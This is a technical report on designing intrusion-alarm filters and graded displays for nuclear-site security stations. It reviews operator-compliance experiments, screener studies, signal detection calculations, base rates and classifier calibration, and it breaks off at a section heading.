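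The same filter can belong in different rows of this table for different intrusions. Its d' may average 2.5 over all intruders but be only 1.0 for those who barely disturb the sensor. A site that calculated its break-even rate from the average would then hide alarms caused by such intruders too readily.

### What a graded display needs to beat hiding

A four-stage display keeps about six real events on the screen that the conservative alarm hides. But in 2014, students answered only two thirds of the amber warnings, so they missed about three of the nine real faults among them. They answered only one yellow warning, which gained almost nothing. To make up for the three missed faults, they would have had to answer half of the yellow warnings, or 17.

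If the students had answered every amber warning, however, any real fault they found among the yellow ones would have meant that the graded display left fewer faults unanswered than suppression did. A site could try to achieve this with a rule that operators treat amber exactly like red and turn to yellow when they have time. The display would then leave no more real events unanswered than suppression does, provided the yellow alarms did not slow responses to the others. Neither Berlin experiment gave students such a rule.

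### Matching the odds, or all or nothing

Individuals differ widely around averages such as 56 percent. Some operators answer alarms about as often as the alarms tend to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Most participants did this in the 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues. Other people answer nearly every alarm or hardly any, which is known as extreme responding.

Manzey and colleagues sorted 56 students by these habits in their first experiment, which also used the simulated chemical plant and gave the students no way to check alarms. They counted anyone who answered at least 90 percent of alarms, or ignored at least 90 percent, as an extreme responder.

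| Share of alarms that were real | Students | Answered nearly all | Answered some | Ignored nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% or 50% | 35 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 70% or 90% | 21 | 16 | 5 | 0 |

When half the alarms or fewer were real, average compliance looked like almost perfect probability matching largely because it combined people who ignored nearly every alarm with people who answered some. The second group tended to answer a larger share of alarms than were real, answering 20 percent when 10 percent were real and 66 percent when half were real.

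An alarm station may have only one operator on duty, so how often that person answers alarms matters more than a group average. With the Berlin liberal alarm, an operator who answered every alarm would leave 1 of 30 real events unanswered, while one who ignored nine alarms in ten would leave about 27 of 30. A conservative threshold removes much of this variation between operators if everyone obeys it, as the identical error counts in the 2019 experiment illustrate.

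Average compliance rose sharply when the share of real alarms went from 50 to 70 percent. The conservative alarm in the 2019 experiment raised that share from 43 to 69 percent, which helps explain why everyone obeyed it. A stricter threshold might not increase compliance as sharply where intrusions are so rare that most alarms would still be false.

The scoring also encouraged this pattern. Both Berlin comparisons of graded and binary alarms penalized missed faults and needless repairs equally. A student who answered all 68 liberal alarms would make 40 errors, of which 39 were needless repairs and one was a missed fault. A student who ignored them all would make only 30 errors and have more time to order chemicals, so the scoring rewarded students for ignoring real faults. With the conservative alarm, a student who answered every alarm would make 18 errors, so answering was the better strategy.

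If a miss were instead ten times as bad as a needless response, operators should answer any alert with more than a one in 11 chance of being real, including the yellow warnings. Operators who did so would leave one real event in 30 unanswered with the liberal alarm or either graded system, and seven in 30 with the conservative alarm. Hiding alarms would then have an advantage only if operators kept ignoring alarms worth answering, and only evidence about trained staff can show how often they do.

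### Do trained screeners answer more?

Airport security staff have more reason than students to take a missed threat seriously. David Huegli describes a simulated test of professional baggage screeners in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss security research centre. Software drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners judged from the X-ray image whether the threat was real.

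A liberal version of the software alarmed on 86 percent of explosives and 20 percent of harmless bags. About 30 percent of its alarms were real, and screeners agreed with 28 percent of all its alarms. A conservative version alarmed on 60 percent of explosives and 5 percent of harmless bags. About half of its alarms were real, and screeners agreed with 48 percent of all its alarms.

Those compliance rates cannot be used directly in the break-even formula, because they include false alarms that the screeners were right to reject. But screeners also dismissed about half of the liberal system's correct alarms for bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a complete bomb recognisable. That reduces the system's detection rate from 86 percent to about 43 percent, below the 60 percent the conservative system could have achieved if screeners had accepted all its alarms. They did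 not accept all of them, and together with the conservative system they detected less than 60 percent of bare explosives. People who can examine an image evidently follow a conservative system's alarms less automatically than students who see only a red light.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) found the same reluctance in a later test of 100 screeners at an international airport, reported in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. They hid simulated bombs in laptops and other electrical devices. The software marked 12 of 16 bombs and about 9 percent of harmless images, and the screeners knew these rates. One group saw the devices in separate trays, and another saw them inside packed bags, where they were harder to inspect.

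| Share of bombs found | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 12 the software marked | 58% | 46% |
| Of the 4 it did not mark | 40% | 18% |
| Of all 16 | About 54% | About 39% |
| By the software alone | 75% | 75% |

The figures for all 16 bombs are calculated from the two rows above them. In trays, the marked bombs that screeners acted on made up about 44 percent of the total. A stricter version of the software that marked 44 percent of bombs would have matched that only if screeners had acted on every alarm.

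The second row gives a rare estimate of the value of keeping low-scoring cases visible. The software did not mark four bombs, but their images stayed on the screen, and the average screener found between one and two of the four in trays and fewer than one in packed bags. Screeners would have missed those bombs if the unmarked images had been hidden. Hiding them might have helped screeners catch some of the marked bombs they missed, by giving them more time for each image, but Huegli and colleagues did not test this.

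They recommend instead sending every marked bag for a further search, leaving the screener no choice. In the break-even formula, this raises compliance to 100 percent, and a liberal threshold then always finds at least as many real events as a conservative one. The number of searches limits this approach, since CASRA considers it practical to search 5 percent of bags but not 20 percent. An alarm station could likewise require operators to open the video for every alarm shown, as long as the alarms came slowly enough, though operators could still misjudge what they saw.

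### When removing false alerts costs nothing

A filter that hid only false alerts would lose no real events, and it might help the operator detect more of them. Layman and Roden measured how large that improvement might be in a computer security experiment, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). They gave 52 volunteers 50 alarms each about logins from two distant cities. One group's list had 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other's had seven real and 43 false. Participants could study the details of every alarm and consult written guidance before deciding whether to pass it to a senior analyst.

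The group with fewer false alerts finished the whole list faster, in a median of 13.4 minutes against 18.8. When it passed on an alarm, it was also correct much more often, at a median of 80 percent against 33 percent. That difference is partly due to the lists themselves, since a group with 43 false alarms to judge has more chances to pass one on wrongly.

The share of real alarms detected did not differ significantly between the groups. The average was higher in the group with fewer false alerts (78 percent against 69 percent), but the median was slightly lower (83 percent against 86 percent). One list had only seven real alarms, so a single mistake moved a participant's score by 14 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the difference in averages were real, a filter that produced the same improvement could hide up to about 11 percent of real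 alarms before the filter and operator together missed more than the operator would without it. If detection did not improve, hiding even one real alarm would be a net loss.

Unlike the Berlin students, these participants had no second task and no reason to hurry. One member of the group with more false alerts reported passing on many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, and it suggests that people who can examine each alarm without hurrying may keep answering real ones despite many false alerts. Examining each alarm takes time, though, which operators at a busy alarm station may not have.

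### Building a system that misses more

The conservative alarm performed best in Zirk and colleagues' experiment, but they do not recommend it without reservation. Engineers of safety-critical systems normally prefer a false alarm to a miss, and a developer may be held responsible for a critical event that a system failed to signal. If an operator ignores a real alarm, the system has at least raised it. Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers would accept the greater responsibility that comes with a conservative alarm, even to reduce the total number of misses.

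They see medicine as a possible exception. A patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a stricter alarm may sound later rather than not at all. An intruder may also trigger more sensors on the way in, but the guards then have less time to respond.

Zirk and colleagues suggest four stages as a compromise for most other settings. The system still signals nearly every real event, and users tend to concentrate on the upper stages as they would with a conservative alarm. But in their experiment, the four-stage system left significantly more real faults unanswered than the conservative alarm did. Zirk and colleagues also mention letting operators adjust the threshold, which few researchers had tested.

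Where the label appears may affect how well the compromise works. In *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer, 2025), participants classified images or other sensory information and could ask for an automated aid's advice on each case. They did best when a graded cue was part of the display they were judging. When the cue appeared separately, they asked for graded advice less often than for binary advice and performed worse with it. An alarm station might therefore do better to show the likelihood within the video picture than in a separate list, though the experiment did not involve alarms or video.

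The evidence that a stricter alarm reduces joint misses rests mainly on one 2019 experiment with about 15 people in each group. In a 2012 Berlin study by Merkel and Wiczorek, a stricter threshold raised compliance but left the total number of misses unchanged. In another experiment from the same laboratory, with slightly different thresholds, four stages did significantly better than three. No direct replication of the 2019 comparison appears to have been published by December 2026.

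The setting also differed greatly from an alarm station. The students spent about 20 minutes on the main task and knew the odds behind each colour, and almost one container in three was faulty. Faults received low scores by chance, whereas an intruder may be trying to look harmless. The students also had to decide from a coloured light alone, with no video to check whether the alarm was real.

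## What changes when the operator can check the alarm

Unlike the Berlin students, an alarm station operator can usually check the video from the zone before deciding. The German Research Foundation (DFG), in its description of a baggage screening project, calls this habit of checking the raw data "informed compliance". If operators check the video for nearly every alarm and recognise what they see, hiding the low-scoring alarms could make them miss more real events than it helps them catch.

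### The same alerts with and without a check

Wiczorek and colleagues built on an earlier experiment with 60 participants in four groups. Two of the groups could check a container by clicking a button to open a picture, which showed 15 green marks if the container was sound and 16 if it was faulty, so anyone who counted correctly knew the answer. The other two groups could only repair a container or let it pass.

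A container arrived every eight seconds for about 15 minutes. The ordering task, the scoring and the numbers of binary and three-stage alerts matched those in the later comparison of two, three and four stages. About 29 of the 68 binary alarms were real. In the graded display, 14 of the 16 red alarms and about 15 of the 52 warnings were real.

| Average response | Binary alarms | Graded, red alarms | Graded, warnings |
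|---|---|---|---|
| No check available: answered | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Check available: inspected first | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Check available: answered without inspecting | 1% | 63% | 1% |

When people could check, they inspected more than nine in ten binary alarms and warnings, and they made far fewer wrong decisions with either display. The graded display led to fewer wrong decisions than the binary one only when people could not check.

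People with the graded display still completed more orders, whether or not they could check the alarms. The experimenters concluded that checking took time from the orders only with the binary alarm, but their statistical test showed no sign that the effect of checking differed between the two displays.

### How many real events went unanswered

The experimenters counted missed faults and needless repairs together as wrong decisions, and wrote that grading had reduced both. But the response rates suggest that people who could not check missed slightly more faults with grading, as estimated earlier. The next table extends that estimate to needless repairs and to the groups that could check.

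| Calculated for 100 containers, 30 of them faulty | Missed faults | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, no check | 9.7 | 27 |
| Three-stage, no check | 11.5 | 13 |
| Binary, with check | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| Three-stage, with check | 2 | 2 |

These counts are calculated rather than published. They assume that people without a check answered real and false alerts of the same colour equally often, that every check gave the right answer, and that nobody acted on a container the system had passed. The gap of about two misses between the first two rows is too small to show that grading did harm. In one place the experimenters give the binary response rate as 67 percent, which would halve the gap. But the figures suggest that grading reduced wrong decisions mainly by halving needless repairs, as Wiczorek and colleagues later found with a similar set-up.

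When operators can check alarms, showing every alert clearly works better than using the conservative alarm, which left about seven of 30 faults unanswered. People who could check a liberal binary alarm would have missed about three. They acted correctly on about 93 percent of its real alarms, well above the break-even rate of 79 percent. The Berlin experiments therefore support hiding alarms mainly when operators cannot or do not check them.

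The time saved by the graded display may not carry over to an alarm station. People made about 63 checks with the binary alarm and about 54 with the graded one. The whole saving came from the red alarms, because people repaired ten of those 16 containers without checking them. An alarm station operator is unlikely to skip the video for the alarm most likely to be real, since the guards need to know who is there and where. Labels could still save time if operators checked alarms marked "unlikely" less often, but the participants who could check did so as often for warnings as for binary alarms.

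People who could check the alarms also trusted both systems more than people who could not. During the session, however, their trust in the binary alarm rose slightly, while their trust in the graded one fell. The experimenters suggest that people with the graded display mostly inspected warnings, so a larger share of what they inspected was harmless. Operators who open every "unlikely" alarm could lose trust in their system for the same reason.

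### Effort and workload

In three experiments with 200 students, Manzey and colleagues tested how persistent this checking is. The share of alarms that were real again ranged from 10 to 90 percent. In the first of these experiments, a check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on orders. Students inspected nearly all the alarms even when only one in ten was real, although the researchers had expected them to ignore most in that case. No student ignored 90 percent or more of the alarms. In the experiment without a check, almost half of the students there had ignored that many when half the alarms or fewer were real.

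When 90 percent of alarms were real, many students accepted the one in ten risk of a needless repair and acted without checking, but when 10 percent were real, they would not accept the same risk of missing a fault. Both errors lost the students two points, so uncertainty alone does not explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story made misses seem worse, or that people feel better about a mistake made by following an alarm than by ignoring one. Either tendency would help an alarm station operator avoid misses.

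Students made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms when one in ten was real, but they would have been right on 90 percent by ignoring every alarm. They may have left as many as a fifth of the real alarms unanswered, if all their errors were misses. Checking also took time from the other task. In the conditions where half the alarms or fewer were real, students completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without a check.

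In the next experiment, students had to check both temperature and pressure, which raised the time per check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but only three of 60 ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. Adding a third task had a much larger effect. When Manzey and colleagues restored the shorter check but also had students open and close valves in a set order, students ignored most alarms if only one in ten was real. Three of the 12 students in that condition ignored more than 90 percent. When three in ten were real, checking remained the most common response.

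Operators may therefore stop checking alarms even when the video is one click away. They may also have to answer the radio, let vehicles through a gate and keep records. The experiments presented one container at a time, so alarms never formed a queue. At 45 seconds per assessment, operators will not have time to open every alarm in a storm, however willing they are to check.

The students could also check containers that had raised no alarm. Almost nobody did so when the absence of an alarm was correct 98 percent of the time. When it was correct 93 percent of the time, students checked about 40 percent of these containers, but only about 9 percent after the third task was added. If a site hid low-scoring alarms but let operators open them on request, a busy operator with a good filter would probably seldom do so.

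In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that when they made checking more demanding, people did no better with graded alarms than with binary ones, even though skipping a longer check saves more time. Changing the proportions of the different alert types made no difference to performance either. The time saved in the 60-person experiment is thus weak support for adding labels at a site where assessment is slow.

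### When the picture leaves doubt

The Berlin checks always showed whether an alarm was true. But a video picture may show only a dark shape at the edge of the light, or nothing because the cause has moved out of view. In a 2008 experiment by Bustamante, people could consult gauges but still had at least a 12 percent chance of being wrong after doing so. The gauges improved the performance of people with binary alarms but not of those with graded ones, possibly because the graded alarms already gave people enough information that checking further seemed unnecessary.

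Signal detection theory shows how doubtful pictures change the comparison between designs. Suppose the video separates people from harmless causes with a sensitivity of d', and that its errors are independent of the filter's. An operator who opens an alarm and combines the label with the picture in the best way recognises this share of real events:

share recognised = Φ(d' / 2 − ln β / d')

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets, and β, defined earlier, is the strength of evidence the operator requires. If misses and needless responses are equally bad, β is about 2.5 for a warning that is real 29 percent of the time. With a d' of 2, the operator recognises 71 percent of the real events behind such warnings. The operator would recognise 80 percent if the same events appeared as unlabelled binary alarms. The low label causes this difference by raising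 β.

The next table applies the formula to the Berlin alarm systems and assumes that the operator opens every alarm shown.

| Calculated misses, of 30 real events | All alarms, unlabelled | All alarms, two labels | Conservative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor video (d' of 1) | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Fair video (d' of 2) | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Good video (d' of 3) | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Video that always settles the matter | 1 | 1 | 7 |

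With fair or good video, showing every alarm leaves fewer real events unanswered than the conservative threshold does. With poor video, the conservative threshold leaves fewer unanswered, because an operator who sees every alarm has to rely on how likely alarms are to be real and dismisses many real ones. The labelled display matches the conservative threshold at a d' of about 1.25, and the unlabelled display matches it at about 1.5. Better cameras and lighting could therefore matter as much to the choice of design as a better filter.

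The reversal depends on treating a miss and a needless guard call as equally bad. If a miss were ten times as bad, showing every alarm would leave fewer misses even with poor video. But an operator with unlabelled alarms would then call the guards for about 36 of the 39 harmless ones, which few sites could sustain.

### What professional screeners do with a picture

Of the professionals that researchers have tested, airport screeners are most like alarm station operators, because they judge an automated alarm by looking at an image. In the 2022 test by Huegli and colleagues, with bombs hidden in electrical devices, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms. They looked at every image and had up to 15 seconds for each, so they dismissed these alarms mostly because they misjudged the images.

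The screeners accepted only 13 percent of the false alarms in trays and 8 percent in bags, so they were clearly using the images. Combined with their responses to correct alarms, these averages imply a d' of about 1.3 for both trays and bags. Near that value, showing every case and hiding the low-scoring ones work equally well. The similar values also suggest that packed bags made screeners more reluctant to report a bomb without making them much worse at telling true alarms from false ones. This is a rough calculation, and the difference in accepted false alarms could be due to chance.

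Screeners did much better when the images showed recognisable bombs. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The software marked 48 of the 64 bombs (75 percent, as in 2022), and the screeners found between 90 and 93 percent of all the bombs. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must also have found about ten of the 16 that the software missed. They could not have found those ten if the display had hidden unmarked images.

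The bombs in the 2025 test had visible parts such as wires and detonators, which screeners learn to recognise. The software's alarms were also more reliable. About 60 percent marked a real bomb, compared with 26 percent in 2022, so screeners had better reason to take them seriously. The analysis left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which raises the average a little. An alarm station with one operator on duty will sometimes have to rely on its weakest operator.

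*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an experiment with 122 screeners. It appears to be the experiment summarised in the CASRA newsletter, in which screeners complied less when fewer of the alarms were real. Software with a higher d' helped a great deal where screeners did poorly on their own, but added little where they already did well. Hügli and colleagues advise giving operators clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alarms are real.

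An alarm can also draw attention to the wrong part of a picture. In the 2025 test, some of the software's false alarms marked a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. Screeners who received such alarms had a miss rate for knives about eight percentage points higher than those whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. Similarly, an operator checking a fence alarm could see a deer, assume it caused the alarm and close the video without noticing a person further along the zone.

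The 2025 study repeats the earlier advice to send every marked bag for a further search, and adds that screeners should still inspect all the images, including the unmarked ones. A nuclear site could adopt the same rule by sending a patrol whenever the filter scores an alarm high, whatever the video seems to show, and still having the operator open every other alarm.

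## What a likelihood label can mean when attacks are very rare

In the Berlin experiments, 30 of every 100 containers were faulty, so a red alert could be right nearly nine times in ten. At a nuclear site, almost no alarms come from attacks. A label that gave the true chance of an attack would therefore read "very unlikely" on nearly every alarm, even with an excellent filter.

### One alarm in 100,000

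Bayes' rule shows why, and it is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 percent, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the cause is an attack than if it is harmless. Suppose one alarm in 100,000 is an attack, and the sensor's signal has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The odds of an attack rise from 1:99,999 to 1,000:99,999, which is still only about a 1 percent chance.

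Both figures are generous. At a site with 200 alarms a day, one attack in 100,000 alarms would mean an attack every 500 days. Few filters provide evidence as strong as 1,000 to 1. In the standard model with two bell curves, a real event with an average score has a likelihood ratio of e^(d'²/2). The Berlin detector has a d' of 1.7, which gives a ratio of about 4. A filter would need a d' of about 3.7 to reach 1,000.

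Cazares points out that when threats are this rare, a system can have a high positive predictive value only if it almost never gives a false alarm. For half of all "attack" labels to be right, the filter could mislabel only one harmless alarm in 100,000, even if it caught every attack.

Harmless people make the problem harder. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 alarms come from people, with 499 caused by maintenance workers, guards and the like, and one by an attacker. A filter that recognised people perfectly would raise the chance that an alarm is an attack to only 1 in 500. To raise it further, someone has to find out who the person is.

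### An experiment at 10 and 90 percent

Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, tested whether the base rate changes the value of graded alarms. Forty students did tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks like those in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, on two simulated 20-minute flights. They could ignore an alarm or acknowledge it to see more about the engine. The probability of a malfunction was 10 percent for some students and 90 percent for others, so a larger share of alarms were real in the second group. Within each group, some students had binary alarms and others had graded ones.

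Students were scored on how well they chose which alarms to acknowledge, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 10 percent condition, they scored 0.51 with binary alarms and 0.77 with graded ones. In the 90 percent condition, they scored 0.50 with both. They got that score by acknowledging practically every alarm, true or false, rather than by guessing, so the labels could not help.

If the published scores for accuracy and response bias have their usual definitions, they give a rough estimate of how students responded at 10 percent. With binary alarms, students acknowledged about 42 percent of true alarms and 40 percent of false ones. With graded alarms, they acknowledged about 70 percent of true alarms and 16 percent of false ones.

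Clark and Bustamante describe 10 percent as a low, realistic base rate, but it is 10,000 times the rate in the example above. Evidence of 10 to 1 makes a malfunction more likely than not when the base rate is 10 percent, but leaves the chance of an attack at 0.01 percent when the base rate is one in 100,000. The students also met real malfunctions during a short session, so the study cannot show how people treat labels after months without a real event. Clark and Bustamante measured only whether the students acknowledged alarms and left the corrective action that follows to later work.

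### What else a label could refer to

A site could label each alarm with the chance that a person is in the zone, instead of the chance of an attack. If one alarm in 200 comes from a person, evidence that favours a person by 1,000 to 1 gives a probability of 83 percent. The operator can check this label against the video every day, which isn't possible with an "attack" label at a site that never has an attack. However, the operator must still judge whether the person is an attacker, which is the hardest part. The alarms with the highest label will usually come from maintenance workers, and operators may come to expect that.

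Relative bands avoid probabilities. The console could mark the top 5 percent of each day's alarms as "high", or 10 alarms on a day with 200. However, it would still mark 10 of those 200 if nobody had come near the fence, and it would mark 100 on a stormy day with 2,000 alarms. An intruder's alarm could also fall into a lower band just because many people were working along the perimeter that day.

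Displaying the likelihood ratio keeps the filter's evidence separate from the base rate. Cazares suggests estimating how common threats are from past records or intelligence, and notes that the estimate can vary with time and place. If a warning raised the base rate to one attack in 1,000 alarms, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 would make an attack about as likely as not, even though the sensor and filter were unchanged. Operators who saw the ratio could allow for the warning themselves. But they could easily mistake "1,000 to 1" for the odds of an attack, and Bartlett and McCarley found that people used likelihood ratios no better than other formats. The ratio also depends on the harmless causes that an attack is compared with, so a signal that is strong evidence on a dry day may be weak evidence in heavy rain.

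Bands can instead correspond to what the operator should do. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose such a rule for a car's camera. The car keeps a detection if its probability of being a real object is at least 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The next table applies the rule to an alarm station, with invented values of λ and a base rate of one attack in 100,000 alarms.

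| Action | Needless actions accepted per attack caught | Lowest probability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the video ahead of other alarms | 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 to 1 |
| Send a patrol | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 to 1 |
| Call out the response force | 100 | 1% | 1,000 to 1 |

On these figures, an alarm with a 1 percent chance of being an attack justifies calling out the response force. Labelling it "very unlikely" would be accurate but would encourage the operator not to call them out. Action bands can also account for an alarm's location.

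The drawback of action bands is that somebody has to decide how many needless patrols a missed attack is worth, and then supply a base rate that nobody knows. Each row of the table differs from the next by a factor of ten, so a tenfold error in the base rate would put alarms one row too high or too low. Action bands also require the filter's probabilities to be right in absolute terms.

### Calibration and the base rate

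*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives the usual definition of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a probability p, a fraction of about p are real. Researchers often measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of cases that were real, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

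A well-calibrated label can still be uninformative. If one alarm in 100,000 is an attack, a filter that assigns every alarm a probability of 0.001 percent is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the operator tell attacks from harmless alarms. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) found a milder case among classifiers for attacks on computer networks. One older method had a calibration error of only 0.037 but ranked a random attack above a random harmless event 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

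Classifiers for rare events often start out badly calibrated because engineers balance the training data. They do this because a classifier that learns mostly from harmless cases can appear accurate while finding no rare events. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was right about 97 percent of the time, while always predicting the more common class was right 97.68 percent of the time. To balance the data, engineers discard common cases, duplicate rare ones, or create artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, as the popular method SMOTE does.

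A classifier trained on equal numbers of intrusions and harmless events learns a base rate of 50 percent. If a signal is equally typical of both, the classifier gives it a 50 percent probability of being an intrusion, whereas the true probability is the site's actual base rate, the share of events there that are intrusions. A nuclear site can hardly avoid this problem because it has to train the classifier largely on staged intrusions, whose share of the data depends on how many the testers carried out.

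The correction uses Bayes' rule again. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give it for any number of classes, and with two it becomes:

corrected odds = classifier's odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

After balanced training, the training odds of an attack are 1 to 1, and a score of 99.9 percent means odds of 999 to 1. If the real odds of an attack are 1 to 99,999, multiplying the score's odds by 1/99,999 gives odds of about 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1 percent.

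| Classifier's output after balanced training | Corrected, if 1 alarm in 200 is real | Corrected, if 1 alarm in 100,000 is real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.009% |
| 99% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 1% |

Recent tests confirm that balancing makes predicted probabilities less accurate. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained medical risk models on ten data sets with more than 600,000 patients. Balancing made the predicted risks less accurate and did not improve the models' ranking of patients. In Liu's tests on five public data sets, discarding common cases did the most harm. Where common cases outnumbered rare ones 70 to 1, discarding them raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395, though mostly because only about 50 training cases were left. On a larger data set with a ratio of about 3 to 1, the error rose from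 0.022 to 0.123.

The formula assumes that balancing changes only how common each class is. SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like, which is probably why the formula did not reduce the average error in Liu's tests, which was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Refitting the probabilities to real cases set aside from training reduced it to 0.026. But a site with no real attacks has none to set aside, and refitting on staged attacks would again introduce an artificial base rate.

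The formula also doesn't correct other errors. If a classifier overstates the odds tenfold before the correction, it still overstates them tenfold afterwards, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains in terms of log odds. Standard recalibration also doesn't adapt a classifier to a base rate that changes later, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes.

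Saerens and colleagues also offer a way to estimate an unknown base rate from new, unlabelled cases. The procedure adjusts the classifier's probabilities, averages them to get a new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In a simulation where the true rate was 10 percent, the estimates averaged 14.7 percent. An error of that size would be tolerable in many settings, but when the base rate is one in 100,000, an error of even a tenth of a percentage point is 100 times the base rate.

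### When the weather or the attack changes

Fog, rain and darkness change the signals that people and harmless events produce, so adjusting the base rate isn't enough. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors for cars on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. Three detectors from the YOLO family stayed well calibrated in all conditions, with calibration errors below 0.03. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night.

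Even the well-calibrated detectors missed many more people in the dark. The smallest YOLO model found 45 percent of people on clear days and 25 percent at night, while its calibration error fell slightly. Calibration error covers only the objects a detector reports, so it doesn't reflect the people the detector misses. An alarm station's labels could likewise be trustworthy while its sensors and filter missed more intruders than usual.

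Thresholds set in good weather can fail in the same way. Taylor and colleagues wanted a detector to miss no more than 20 percent of objects. With a threshold chosen on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought misses back to 20 percent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

A filter can also meet its target on average but miss it on the cases that matter most. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) set thresholds so that two camera systems would miss at most 5 percent of images with fire or smoke. Both met the target overall but missed more than 8 percent of the images that showed only smoke, often the first sign of a fire.

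Calibration errors can also understate the danger. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) describes a classifier for camera traps in African forests, tested as a filter for alarms about crop-raiding animals. The classifier removed all 11 false alarms that an earlier version had let through, but missed five real alarms, compared with three for the earlier version. Its confidence scores were too low in the field, and its developers warn against treating them as calibrated probabilities.

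Calibration suffers most when new kinds of attack appear. When Santillana tested network classifiers on later days that included a kind of attack absent from their training data, every method's calibration error rose from about 0.04 on familiar data to about 0.4. Methods that re-estimate the base rate could not correct this, because they rely on attacks looking as they did in training.

### A band in which nothing ever happens

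Operators learn how far to trust a label from what happens after it appears. Suppose the lowest band of a graded display receives 95 percent of the site's 200 daily alarms and 5 percent of attacks. If the site is attacked once every 500 days, a real attack would appear in that band on average once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An operator could check all 190 of the band's alarms every day for a whole career and find only wind, rain and animals.

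The operator would thus learn to ignore the lowest band, unless the site added test events to it. Only one alarm in 1.9 million in that band would be an attack, and most of the Berlin students with four-stage alarms ignored yellow warnings even though 18 percent of those were real.

At 45 seconds per alarm, checking the band takes about 2.4 hours a day, or nearly 24,000 hours for each attack found. A nuclear site might reasonably decide that operators should still open these alarms, given what one successful attack could do. It would then have to require the checks, because operators would never learn from their own experience that the checks were worthwhile.

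Past frequencies are also a poor guide to an opponent who adapts. Unlike wind, an attacker can learn which alarms operators ignore and would then have a reason to try to trigger similar ones. The 5 percent in the example comes from intruders who behave like the testers. If every attack fell into the lowest band instead, the band would still hold only one attack in 95,000 alarms. The "very unlikely" label would still be accurate, but an operator who trusted it would miss every attack.

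### Relative order when the numbers are wrong

A defender of scored alarms can reply that the operator often needs to know only which alarm to open next. The base-rate correction supports this reply because it multiplies every alarm's odds by the same factor, which keeps them in the same order. An alarm with evidence of 1,000 to 1 belongs ahead of one with evidence of 10 to 1 whether attacks make up one alarm in ten or one in a million. In Andersen and colleagues' tests, balancing the data distorted the predicted risks but changed the ranking measure by 0.01 or less on average.

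The ranking is less reliable when the attacks change. On the later days of Santillana's data, the best classifier still ranked a random attack above a random harmless event 73 percent of the time, even though its probabilities had become unreliable. The figure was almost 100 percent on a random split of the same data, where training had covered every kind of attack. When Santillana left port scans out of the training data, the classifier ranked them above harmless traffic only 43 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Averaged over the kinds of attack left out one at a time, it classified about 95 percent of the left-out attacks as normal traffic, usually with more than 99.9 percent confidence.

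Ranking alarms by score also assumes that the same base rate applies to every alarm. If an attack is ten times as likely at one gate as elsewhere, an alarm there with evidence of 200 to 1 should come before an alarm elsewhere with evidence of 1,000 to 1. A site can adjust for this with a rough estimate of how risk differs between places, without knowing the absolute chance of an attack. Deciding whether an alarm warrants a patrol, or whether the rest of the list can wait until morning, still requires an absolute threshold.

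## Which design lets a filter's misses be found

A filter could give intruders low scores for years before an attack exposed the fault. A site will learn of the fault sooner only if somebody looks at low-scoring alarms and notices a person in one. The choice of display largely determines who can do this and when.

### Three chances to notice

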